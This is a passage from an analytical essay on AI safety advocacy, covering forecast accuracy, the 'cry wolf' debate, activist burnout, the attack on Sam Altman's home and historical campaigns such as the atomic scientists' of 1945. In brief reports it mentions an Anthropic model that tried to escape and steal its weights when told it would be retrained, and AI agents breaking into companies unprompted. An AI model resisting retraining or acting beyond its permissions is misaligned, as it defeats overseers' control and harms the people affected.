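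In the meantime, people can check the scenario's shorter-term predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they provisionally revised in July to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Most of its descriptions of how people would use AI, such as coding agents that worked more like employees but often bungled tasks, held up well.

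The authors graded their own forecast, and the result depends on how they average very different measures. Still, a forecast that runs about a third too fast is much better than the complete failure some critics describe. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that reality was five months ahead of the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the rest of the story.

### The slump of late 2025

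In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, after Sam Altman had spent months raising expectations. It scored well on benchmarks, but it had bugs, and many users thought it was worse than its predecessor in everyday use. Commentators were also starting to wonder whether AI investment was a bubble. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely's account of interviews with 20 people in AI safety for MIT Technology Review that December, describes how opponents used these doubts. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

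One weak product could not prove that, but it was evidence against the shortest timelines, and many of the people Lovely interviewed had lengthened theirs slightly. Researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." But the advocates feared that Washington would overreact to the disappointment, and that laws such as California's new AI safety act, SB 53, had become vulnerable.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry had therefore come true on a small scale, more than two years early. It is less clear how much the forecasts had reduced trust. Sacks and Krishnan already opposed much of what the advocates wanted, so they may have found GPT-5 a convenient argument rather than a reason to change their minds. The public doesn't seem to have become less worried. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose sharply between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes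 the whole slump.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for years, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". If nobody knows how to control AI that is more capable than people, that is a problem whether such AI arrives in 2027 or 2050. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly said that even AGI within 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem. She added that expected timelines had already shortened from many decades to between a few years and 20.

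Russell's answer works well for the claim that the risk is serious and needs research. It doesn't work for an appeal to act within months, because the short timeline is the reason given for dropping other work. Some prominent advocates also spoke differently from Russell. In Matteo Wong's Atlantic article *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), published the same month GPT-5 came out, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". Nate Soares of MIRI said there was no time left to put adequate technical safeguards in place. Advocates can't fairly use a date while it is frightening and then say that dates were never the point once it starts to look doubtful.

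Events then ended the slump fairly quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. That made it hard to argue that AI had stalled. News of the summer's break-ins and mathematical results reached people outside the industry, and news of Coxon's resignation reached nearly everyone else. Lambert observed that the public adopted some of the most extreme views of the risk when it could have settled on milder ones.

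According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance had read the *AI 2027* scenario, and in July the group behind it gave Axios an early look at its next proposal, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Vance's having read the scenario doesn't show that he believed it, but the group's continued access to the press and government counts against the idea that a year of lengthening timelines had ruined its reputation.

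Advocates can't count on a recovery like this whenever a forecast slips. They regained attention because AI improved faster and behaved worse than many people expected, which they don't control.

### Have AI advocates cried wolf?

In December 2024 the journalist Kevin Roose described "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. In an essay quoted in Gary Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the campaigner Casey Mock went further and called the community's forecasts wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive".

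Around the start of 2025, an advocate who was tired of this accusation asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. No reply gave a clear example from a credible source. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with the advocate, so this was not a thorough search. But critics had every reason to produce a good example if they had one.

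The AI warnings that critics usually cite as false alarms did not predict extinction by a date that has passed. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared disinformation and other misuse, not extinction. The 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, whom critics also accuse of raising false alarms, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast false until 2043.

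In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended outside audits and strict security for AI models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations. It also wanted developers to stop work on, or withdraw, any such model they couldn't prove "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and no catastrophe followed. The recommendation was a precaution, not a forecast, but the threshold looks far too low in hindsight, and a legislator who remembers it might reasonably doubt the next proposed threshold.

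Campaigners can also lose trust by leaving things out, even when they make no prediction. In late 2024 researchers reported an experiment on one of Anthropic's models. They told the model that they would retrain it to behave badly, and in some cases it tried to escape. A popular activist account announced that Anthropic had caught its model trying to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), but didn't mention that researchers had set up the situation. One of the researchers thought this came close to crying wolf, while someone else defended it as a fair short summary. A follower who later learned about the set-up would probably trust the account less.

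Few AI predictions have failed, but that is partly because few have come due and some can never fail, which weakens the defence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has repeatedly declined to give dates. That is reasonable if the date is unknowable, but it also means that a year without a catastrophe can't count against his prediction. The advocate who asked for examples of failed predictions accepted that there has to be a limit, and thought it would be fair to say the community had cried wolf if AI capable of taking over had not appeared within ten years.

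Sceptics have a poor record too. In the summer of 2025, Marcus thought that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", partly because he could find hardly any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, AI agents were breaking into companies without being asked to. The Argument reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that those based on a general dislike of AI, or a general liking for technology, had done strikingly badly.

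*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, is a recent example of the difficulty. Jones wrote on 8 October that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and listed loss of control among the warnings that had not come true. But companies had already lost control of their agents for a time in the summer's break-ins, though the damage was limited. A month after the article, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. People still direct that research, so AI isn't improving itself alone, but the estimate is the kind of evidence Jones thought did not exist.

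Jones also lists Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's old forecast of people on Mars. These were optimistic promises from people selling technology, and their failure is weak evidence about the reliability of people who warn against it. But many AI executives both sell the technology and warn about it, so listeners may hold failed promises against the warnings too.

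### Are the warnings marketing?

*Criti-hype* is criticism that promotes a technology by exaggerating its power. Jones accuses AI companies of it. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a more moderate case in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), accepting that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product. OpenAI and Anthropic hope for enormous stock-market flotations, and investors who pay that much want the most powerful technology in history. Serazio writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely also do routine office work such as answering emails.

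This argument concerns the effect of the warnings, so showing that the speaker is sincere doesn't answer it. The companies' own advertising does cast some doubt on it. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, with AI organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. If talk of extinction helped sales, one might expect the commercials to hint at it. Companies usually attack the safety of their rivals' products rather than their own. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, had animals publicly electrocuted with his competitor's alternating current. But investors may respond to danger differently from consumers, and Serazio offers no evidence about what investors did.

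In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) claims that investors put in billions more every time advocates "scream that AI is going to kill us all". Earlier that year, he suggested that the same talk helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to national survival, and so contributed to the Defense Department's aggressive attempt to get Anthropic's technology for surveillance and autonomous drones.

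If Marcus is right, urgent warnings have sped up the race they were meant to slow. That would be a serious harm, and governments seem especially likely to race in response to a warning that the technology is both near and decisive. But investors and generals could also see what the products did. A coding agent with billions of dollars in revenue attracts money even without the warnings, and Marcus doesn't try to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

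The charge of insincerity is much weaker. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. A marketing department probably would not have approved that statement. Marcus, who finds the extinction scenario unconvincing, accepts that many people at these companies believe it. He rejected several attacks on Coxon as false or unsupported, including claims about how long Coxon was employed and a thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative. But he added that building AI doesn't make someone an expert on how the rest of the world works.

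In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argues that Coxon's resignation from OpenAI was part of an organised media strategy. He blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI and disagrees with the people who want to stop it. His evidence is that Coxon had been a fellow at a London college for political technology in 2021 and had reportedly received a scholarship from a major funder of effective altruism. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was already worried about AI before joining OpenAI, though he grants that the fear "seems heartfelt".

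If these details are accurate, Coxon was already worried on joining the company, so the resignation provides less new evidence about what goes on inside than if Coxon had arrived without any particular worry. A researcher who left terrified after such a start would probably have seen something alarming there. The same history makes the marketing theory less plausible, because someone who took a job to change a company from within was not trying to raise its share price. By the account Goertzel repeats, Coxon also left two months before some of the company's shares would have vested.

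Campaigners plan publicity for almost every cause, and arranging an interview before an announcement doesn't make the announcement false. But the planning can damage trust if the public thinks the announcement is a spontaneous act of conscience and later learns it was planned. Advocates could avoid most of that damage, and deprive critics of an exposé, by disclosing their funding and earlier connections at the start.

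Some critics would remain unconvinced even then. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by The Intercept six days after Coxon's post, objects that a choice between AI apocalypse and salvation leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped to win over critics like Lennard with joint work on evaluation and liability. Experiments suggest that talk of extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, but critics who believe the warnings come from the companies have little reason to ally with the people who repeat them.

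### The missing measurements

Both sides make confident statements about trust without citing any data. Jones writes that the public no longer knows what to believe, and Roose thought people were already discounting the predictions. The closest poll result is Quinnipiac's finding that most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That question covers Altman and Amodei but not Soares, Russell or Kokotajlo, and it is difficult to guess how the answer would carry over to them. Distrust of Anthropic might make Coxon more believable for having left, or it might make people suspicious of anyone who ever worked there.

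Polls on concern about AI also don't show how the warnings have affected trust, because the news in 2026 was bad enough to raise concern whatever people thought of the advocates.

The end of 2027 will allow a test that the climate deadlines never got, because *AI 2027* has a date in its title and many people, but far from all, have read it. Pollsters would need to survey people during 2027, before the outcome is known, asking whether they have heard of the scenario, what they think it predicted, and how far they trust its authors and AI safety groups in general. They would then ask the same people again in 2028. If nothing dramatic has happened by then, a larger fall in trust among those who had heard of the scenario than among those who hadn't would be the first direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect in AI.

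## What a lasting state of emergency does to advocates

In the spring of 2023, an advocate warned online that the world might have only months to agree on a moratorium on advanced AI. One sympathetic reader had other obligations for the next three to six months, and someone asked whether the reader could get out of them. More than three years later, there is no moratorium and people are still campaigning for one. Anyone who dropped other commitments in 2023 to campaign has either kept going for far longer than they expected or stopped.

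Burnout is the usual explanation when committed people stop. According to the review *Burnout*, the psychologist Freudenberger introduced the term to his field and at first used it only for volunteers at a care centre. Christina Maslach later divided it into exhaustion, cynicism and inefficacy (the sense of achieving little). *Organizational Justice, Professional Identification, Empathy, and Meaningful Work During COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that the cynicism protects people from further exhaustion but can make them lose their idealism.

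An urgent campaign could contribute to all three. If disaster is months away, there is always a reason to work another evening, and resting can feel like abandoning people. Someone who has given up their weekends may resent friends who haven't. A campaigner trying to prevent extinction never sees it prevented, and each new AI model looks like another defeat.

Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025) interviewed five Austrian climate activists for *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*. One of them, under the pseudonym Hazel, thought climate activists were under more pressure than other activists because they had a deadline for achieving their aims. Hazel's friends boasted about how much they worked. Another activist, Rose, said that activists set their own tasks, so nobody tells them they have done enough. Looking back, she felt that she had given up her whole life for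 nothing. Beppo was calmer than his colleagues, but wore himself out restraining people who reacted to every problem in "panic mode".

Hazel's remark is direct testimony that a deadline adds to the strain, though it is one person's comparison. Guilt is better documented. Paul Gorski, an activist who studies burnout, told Michigan Public (2020) that activists can feel "like a sellout" for taking a break. The Society Pages describes a study by Gorski and Cher Chen in which education activists felt guilty even talking about burnout. In a related study of 22 American human rights and social justice activists, summarised by GEO, one participant blamed a "culture of martyrdom".

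### How many burn out, and who leaves

Gorski has interviewed more than a hundred activists since 2015. Vice reports that roughly half of those who had burned out left their movements for good. That is a share of the people who had burned out, not of all activists. In a movement of 1,000 activists, the share would be the same whether 100 burned out and 50 left or 600 burned out and 300 left, so interviews with burned-out activists can't establish how many people a movement loses.

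Lord and colleagues repeat an estimate that burnout affects 50% to 60% of activists, but they selected their five participants for having burned out, so their study can't test it. Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 people for *Burnout among disability activists in England* and found that 119 felt at least somewhat burned out. People who are burned out may be especially willing to answer a survey about it, and these respondents mostly blamed the barriers they face as disabled people, not their activism. They were also still active, so the survey doesn't show how many others had quit.

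Urgency isn't the only cause of burnout. When Gorski and his co-authors interviewed 17 American animal rights activists, they found that infighting and the movement's culture also contributed. To learn why people leave, researchers need to compare them with people who stayed.

*Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* (Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues, 2026) compares current and former activists, using 2022 interviews with 35 young climate activists in California. Burnout was evidently common, but those who had left didn't name it more often than those who had stayed. Fourteen of the 18 who were still active named burnout or overwork as an obstacle, compared with 9 of the 17 who had left.

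The people who stayed and those who left differed most in their belief that the group could succeed, which came up in 94% of interviews with stayers and 53% of interviews with leavers. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Fear may also be a poor long-term motive. Twelve of the 17 leavers said climate anxiety had kept them involved, compared with 6 of the 18 stayers, while anger was more common among the stayers. But the researchers counted 61 reasons and obstacles, and with so few people, some gaps of this size will appear by chance.

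A similar study in Sweden comes closer to the question of short windows. For *Remaining in or leaving climate activism*, Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 current and 13 former members of the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The former members had stayed for an average of 1.4 years, and some had joined expecting a short period of intense commitment. One complained that the founders had designed the organisation to attract many people within six months rather than to last for years, so it was bad at making decisions and handling conflict.

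Most of the activists who stayed took a longer view. One rejected the idea that there would be a moment when it was "too late". Another expected the struggle to last for decades but still thought the next decade crucial, so people can pace themselves while believing a problem is urgent. Their patience may be a result of staying rather than the reason they stayed. A longer view is also easier for climate activists, because preventing a fraction of a degree of warming is worthwhile even after a target has been missed. An AI campaigner who believes in a point of no return can't honestly take the same view.

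Many activists withdraw for more ordinary reasons, because people who drop everything for a campaign eventually have to pay rent or look after a parent. In Extinction Rebellion's own survey of December 2024, "other commitments" were the most common barrier to taking part, and only 13% of respondents said these had not reduced their involvement at all.

### A burning house and a sinking one

The LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* applies this worry to AI safety. It argues that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, because they need to act at once and fear helps them do it. Frightening them makes much less sense if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades. They are in just as much danger, but nobody can stay in a state of fight or flight for that long. Unless they can solve the problem soon, alarm leaves them scared and exhausted in the same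 house.

The writer thought the community had spent about two decades frightening people into giving money, recruiting researchers or frightening others. Each new effort seemed like it might be decisive, and the danger always seemed to be getting closer. A friend compared this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but actually loops. The writer also blamed long-term fear for people behaving worse, including lying about the purpose of projects and showing contempt for outsiders.

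The promise to reconsider in 2028 if little had changed was meant to break the loop. The writer wanted it to work like a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell if a price falls too far. Setting the date in advance matters because, by 2028, there will probably be new reasons to think the danger is imminent.

The main reply was that 2028 is too early to abandon a strategy because nothing has happened. One commenter thought that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period for AGI, so in 2028 about 80% of recorded predictions could still prove correct. The post's writer hadn't known this, having mostly heard people worry about the next few years. That exchange suggests that the shortest forecasts also dominate what people hear inside the community, so some members may be more frightened than the typical forecast justifies.

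Another reader agreed that burnout was a real problem but thought the plan was backwards. If the critical period is still some years away, the reader argued, people should take it easier now and work harder as it approaches, with a few always working at full intensity in case it comes early.

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast makes 2028 a better checkpoint than it was when the post appeared. But the post's condition will probably never be met, because after the break-ins of 2026 the situation no longer feels as it did in June 2025. The argument about exhaustion still holds, since even an emergency that unfolds faster than expected may last longer than advocates can keep up an emergency pace.

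### What an emergency gives people

Alarm can also energise people. Margaret Klein Salamon, a clinical psychologist who co-founded the campaign group The Climate Mobilization, argued in a 2016 paper that people and societies have an "emergency mode" in which they prioritise one problem and put extraordinary resources into solving it. She distinguished this from panic, describing people in emergency mode as focused and productive. She argued that people are more likely to enter it if they see others treating the problem as an emergency and have a clear way to help. Her model was the American home front in the Second World War.

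The comparison explains why emergencies can bring out people's best work, but it also shows what most campaigns lack. American workers in wartime were paid, the government organised the effort, and they could follow the armies' progress on a map. The United States was also at war for less than four years. A volunteer trying to stop superintelligence usually has none of these supports, except perhaps the short duration.

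Still, activism often makes people feel better. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed young people in Britain for a year, comparing environmental activists and volunteers with others their age. After six months, the activists and volunteers had become more distressed about the climate than the comparison group, but they also had more hope, stronger social connections and better wellbeing. By the end of the year, their wellbeing was still better, and their climate distress had fallen below its starting level.

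This is stronger evidence than interviews that ask people to remember how they felt. But only 127 of the 241 participants were still answering after a year, and anyone who had burned out was probably less likely to fill in another survey. The researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics at the start, but that can't correct for what happened to them afterwards. Their activist group also included local volunteers, whose work is rarely an emergency.

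Believing that success is near can also help people keep going. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Cohen-Eick, Shuman and colleagues studied people who repeatedly joined Israel's year-long protest against Prime Minister Netanyahu. According to Eklöf and colleagues' summary of the results, people were more likely to continue if they thought the movement was close to achieving its aim and if they weren't exhausted. Advocates who make short-window appeals tell people that failure is close. They will probably sustain people's involvement better if they also give them a reason to think success is within reach soon.

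Fear of AI has led some people to change careers, with good results. One campaigner left work on the energy transition to start an organisation concerned with existential risk. About two years later, in 2023, he could point to roughly ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers and a motion passed by the Dutch parliament. He wasn't sure that everyone should drop everything, but he thought public awareness deserved far more effort than it was getting.

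### Strain inside AI safety

Evidence about burnout in AI safety is mostly personal accounts, which conflict. One reader who responded to the 2028 post said burnout was a big reason they decided to relax. Another said they had worked as hard as possible since about 2015 and expected to work about as hard if timelines were 5 years shorter or 15 years longer. They blamed their periods of exhaustion on their workplace and their own mistakes. Someone else said they had taken about a decade to recover from despair that came partly from learning about existential risk, and were now happier and more productive. People who gave up on AI safety altogether are unlikely to take part in such a discussion.

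Forecasts affect people's mood. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that it had been really nice, psychologically, to see his timelines lengthen, which had not happened between 2020 and 2024. The relief was brief because his timelines began to shorten again in April 2026.

Some people also make major life decisions on the assumption that they have no long-term future. According to the 2028 post, some members of the community wondered whether it was ethical to have children and concluded that there was no point in saving for retirement. When a therapist asked Rose, the Austrian activist, about her future, she wondered why she should earn money if the world was ending. These choices are reasonable only if the forecast is nearly certain. Someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe before retirement still has a 50% chance of needing a pension. Advocates who ask young people to leave university or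 spend their savings are asking them to take a risk whose consequences will become clear only if the advocates are wrong.

Advocates made their most drastic personal commitments in September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet soon began their own hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Reichstadter's strike lasted about a month. Neither company agreed to stop developing more powerful AI.

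Trazzi stayed active in the movement afterwards. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he organised a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. His persistence is a counterexample to the idea that extreme effort always ends in withdrawal, though it doesn't show that hunger strikes are safe or wise. A hunger strike also has to end soon, whereas a campaign can take up 60 unpaid hours a week indefinitely.

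The well-publicised resignations from AI companies are little help in measuring burnout. Leike and Coxon left in protest at what their employers were doing, which is different from being too tired to continue. A useful survey would follow everyone who joined AI safety organisations in a given year and ask those who left why.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that he had written online about existential risk from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack.

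Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. On this view, someone who believes everyone is about to die and sees no effective way to prevent it may come to think violence is justified. Careless language makes this worse. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

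The suspect had already found a campaign group that offered peaceful things to do, which counts against the theory that organisation prevents violence. But posting in a public chat is a weak tie, and a local group that gave him a job and expected him every week might have had more influence. Transformer also points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives we might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Many of those who cheered the attack online seemed angry at billionaires rather than afraid of superintelligence.

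We can't tell from one attack how much urgent advocacy raises the risk of violence. But the attack gives campaigners a strong reason to reject violence explicitly, especially when they describe the danger in the starkest terms. It also gives them a strong reason to offer frightened newcomers something lawful and useful to do.

### Making intense work last

Swedish members of Extinction Rebellion said that starting meetings with a check-in helped them continue. Everyone could say how they were and whether they had too much to do. One member found it comforting to admit to being overloaded without being blamed. The check-ins made it easier to refuse tasks and made it normal for people to contribute different amounts.

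The Californian interviews give little support to the most obvious remedy, taking breaks. Six of the 17 people who had left mentioned taking a week or more off to counter fatigue, compared with 2 of the 18 who had stayed. This is most likely because people take long breaks when they are already in trouble. A break can also cut people off from their friends. Rose and Hazel both felt drawn back before they had recovered because they missed the other activists, whom they saw only through the work. Groups could help by holding social events where nobody hands out tasks. *Overcoming (vegan) burnout* (2025) describes a large gathering that gave vegan activists a rest from a disapproving society and renewed their commitment.

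The Californian results on training are more encouraging. Ten of the 18 stayers said that other members had trained or mentored them, compared with 2 of the 17 leavers. Trained members can also take over from one another. Former activists in Sweden found it hard to step back because nobody could replace them, and one Californian burned out after leading two teams for a long time. A group could limit each leader's term to six months and have the next leader work alongside them for the last two months.

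Fixed-length pushes have less direct evidence behind them. Participants work intensely towards a definite event, such as a vote in a state legislature, and then stop whatever the result. This gives them a reason to expect their effort will matter, and a date after which they can rest without guilt. It fails if the organisers announce a new emergency right after the vote. Some members may leave once the push is over, as some did in Sweden, but a campaign can plan for that if it recruits them for a fixed period.

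Even if Jurkovic is right that only 6 to 12 months remain, whether campaigners should rest depends on how soon they would burn out. Suppose a campaigner can work either 60 hours a week until they collapse or 45 hours a week with four weeks off a year. Over a year, the slower pace comes to 2,160 hours, which would take 36 weeks at the faster one. If the campaigner would collapse before then, the slower pace gets more done, even if the window closes after exactly one year. With a six-month window and two weeks off, the break-even point is 18 weeks. Hours just before a vote matter more than other hours, so it makes sense to save some strength for them.

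## What earlier urgent campaigns won, and how much of it lasted

Extra effort just before a vote is useful only if legislators have a text to vote on that they think would work. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why such votes are so rare. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), Kingdon thought of policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, often because of a dramatic event. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years and sometimes with a different problem in mind. In the politics stream, elections and changes in the public mood determine whether anyone in power wants to act. Policy windows open only when the three streams come together, and most close before anyone uses them.

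Attention shifts faster than anyone can draft a good law, so a proposal usually has to exist before the window opens. Kingdon described ideas circulating among officials, academics and lobbyists, who revise them until they look feasible, affordable and acceptable to voters and politicians. What he called "policy entrepreneurs" then wait for a problem that suits their finished proposal. He built on a 1972 model of organisations that described "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", as quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

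So advocates are right that they may have to hurry, but what they can achieve during a policy window depends on slow work that someone did earlier. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may keep growing only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, attention to a warning that comes without a proposal will probably fade sooner.

After a law has passed or failed, it is easy to say that the policy window was open or closed. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that critics have faulted studies using Kingdon's framework for lacking rigour and failing to define its concepts consistently. The framework works better as a list of things to look for than as a way to predict which laws will pass.

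### Why some laws survive

Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, studied what happens to reforms after they pass. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* covers reforms that benefit the general public but have no powerful interest group behind them. Laws against catastrophic risks mostly fit this description.

In 2021 Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast that the majority behind a law will eventually lose power, and the groups it defeated can come back. He thinks laws last when they create groups that benefit from them, when businesses or consumers make investments that are hard to reverse, and when they divide or weaken their opponents. Laws are most vulnerable in their first decade, before they have built up this support.

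Patashnik cited a study which found that American government programmes had a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of their first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths would do so within a decade. But about 85% of programmes still exist after 20 years. Laws that pass with votes from only one party are more likely to be repealed.

He also considered it a warning sign when a policy spreads small benefits across many people but imposes large, immediate losses on a few. A law to prevent a catastrophe is close to the worst case, because it benefits everybody but nobody can tell when it has saved them, while the companies it restricts know what it costs them.

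The economist Zach Freitas-Groff is more optimistic about how long policies survive. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* compares policies that American voters narrowly approved or narrowly rejected in more than 800 state referendums since 1900. Every result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, so the two groups should have been much alike in other ways. A century later, just under 80% of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed the first time.

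Freitas-Groff found no evidence that passing a policy builds support for it. Policies seem to last because people stop thinking about them after the vote. If so, the fading attention that campaigners usually dread protects what they have already won. It also makes a narrow defeat much more serious, because many defeated proposals never pass. But policies were less likely to last if they had received a lot of news coverage before the vote, and urgent campaigns usually seek as much coverage as they can get.

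The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as surviving if some version of it is still in force, whereas Patashnik also cares whether it still does what its designers intended. A simple ban can remain law for decades without anyone's attention, but an agency needs money, staff and political protection every year, so it probably needs the allies that Patashnik describes.

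### The atomic scientists

In autumn 1945, scientists who had built the atomic bomb told Americans that no defence against it existed and that other countries would soon have one. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts thought the Soviet Union might need four or five years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, expected it to take about twenty. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, so the shorter forecast was right.

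The scientists also wanted to stop the May–Johnson bill, which reached Congress on 3 October 1945. It would have let military officers help run atomic energy and threatened researchers with long prison sentences for breaking secrecy rules. Its House sponsor allowed a single day of hearings. Scientists at the four main Manhattan Project sites agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week, as Garisto recounts in a history for the American Physical Society. They asked for civilian control and less secrecy at home, and for international control of atomic weapons.

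The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation among the scientists' allies. Their pressure won a second day of hearings, and before the end of November President Truman had withdrawn his support for the bill. A Senate committee then spent most of two months learning about nuclear physics with the scientists' help. Senator Brien McMahon sponsored a new bill that put five civilians in charge, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

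The scientists had little time to make their appeal because Congress was about to vote, which anyone could confirm. They had to persuade senators to slow down and write a better law, not to believe that the world would end by a certain date. Their urgent campaign prevented hasty legislation, whereas critics usually expect such campaigns to cause it.

The armed forces still won concessions, including a liaison committee and a clause allowing the president to order the delivery of bombs to them. Ten years later, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission still ran research and production, but the military was taking over the finished weapons and held most of them by the end of the 1950s. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, says the law created only "the appearance of civilian control". Garisto thinks the scientists shaped the next half-century of science in government.

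Boyer is more accurate about the bombs, and Garisto about the research. The commission built a system of national laboratories, which gave universities, contractors and thousands of employees a reason to defend it. Congress abolished the commission in the 1970s, but divided its work between other civilian bodies. Patashnik would expect roughly this pattern.

The campaign for international control failed much faster, although the scientists and their allies had a detailed plan. In March 1946 a government panel that included Robert Oppenheimer proposed a world authority that would own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and talks about enforcement afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*,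 neither side was willing to compromise, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

Melillo (2023), in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, partly blames the scientists' advertising for the failure. From late summer 1946, radio announcers told listeners that ignorance about atomic energy was a keg of dynamite they were sitting on. The advertisements asked people to read newspapers and form discussion groups, but didn't explain how an individual could help bring about international control. The scientists also failed to raise enough money for a pamphlet with more information.

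Experiments on fear and efficacy suggest that this was a real weakness. But better advertisements could have persuaded only Americans, and the Soviet Union was already building its own bomb. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without interference. Melillo's view that the failed campaign "partly opened the door" to the arms race greatly overstates the importance of radio advertising.

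Boyer makes the more serious accusation that the scientists' warnings did harm. The chemist Harold Urey began a 1946 magazine article with "I write this to frighten you", and the office manager of a scientists' group in Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little". They expected frightened people to demand international control. Instead, when Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had taken part in the campaign, concluded a year later that Americans had learned how terrible the weapon was but not that diplomacy was the best way out.

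Boyer probably blames the campaign too much. The Soviet test in 1949 would have frightened Americans even without the physicists' campaign, and he accepts that Soviet policy and anti-communism also mattered. Even so, campaigners who frighten people can't control which remedy those people choose.

Many of the scientists were exhausted and had drifted out of politics by 1947. The organisation they founded, now the Federation of American Scientists, had nearly 2,500 members in 1948, according to its *Our History*, and it still exists.

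### The nuclear freeze

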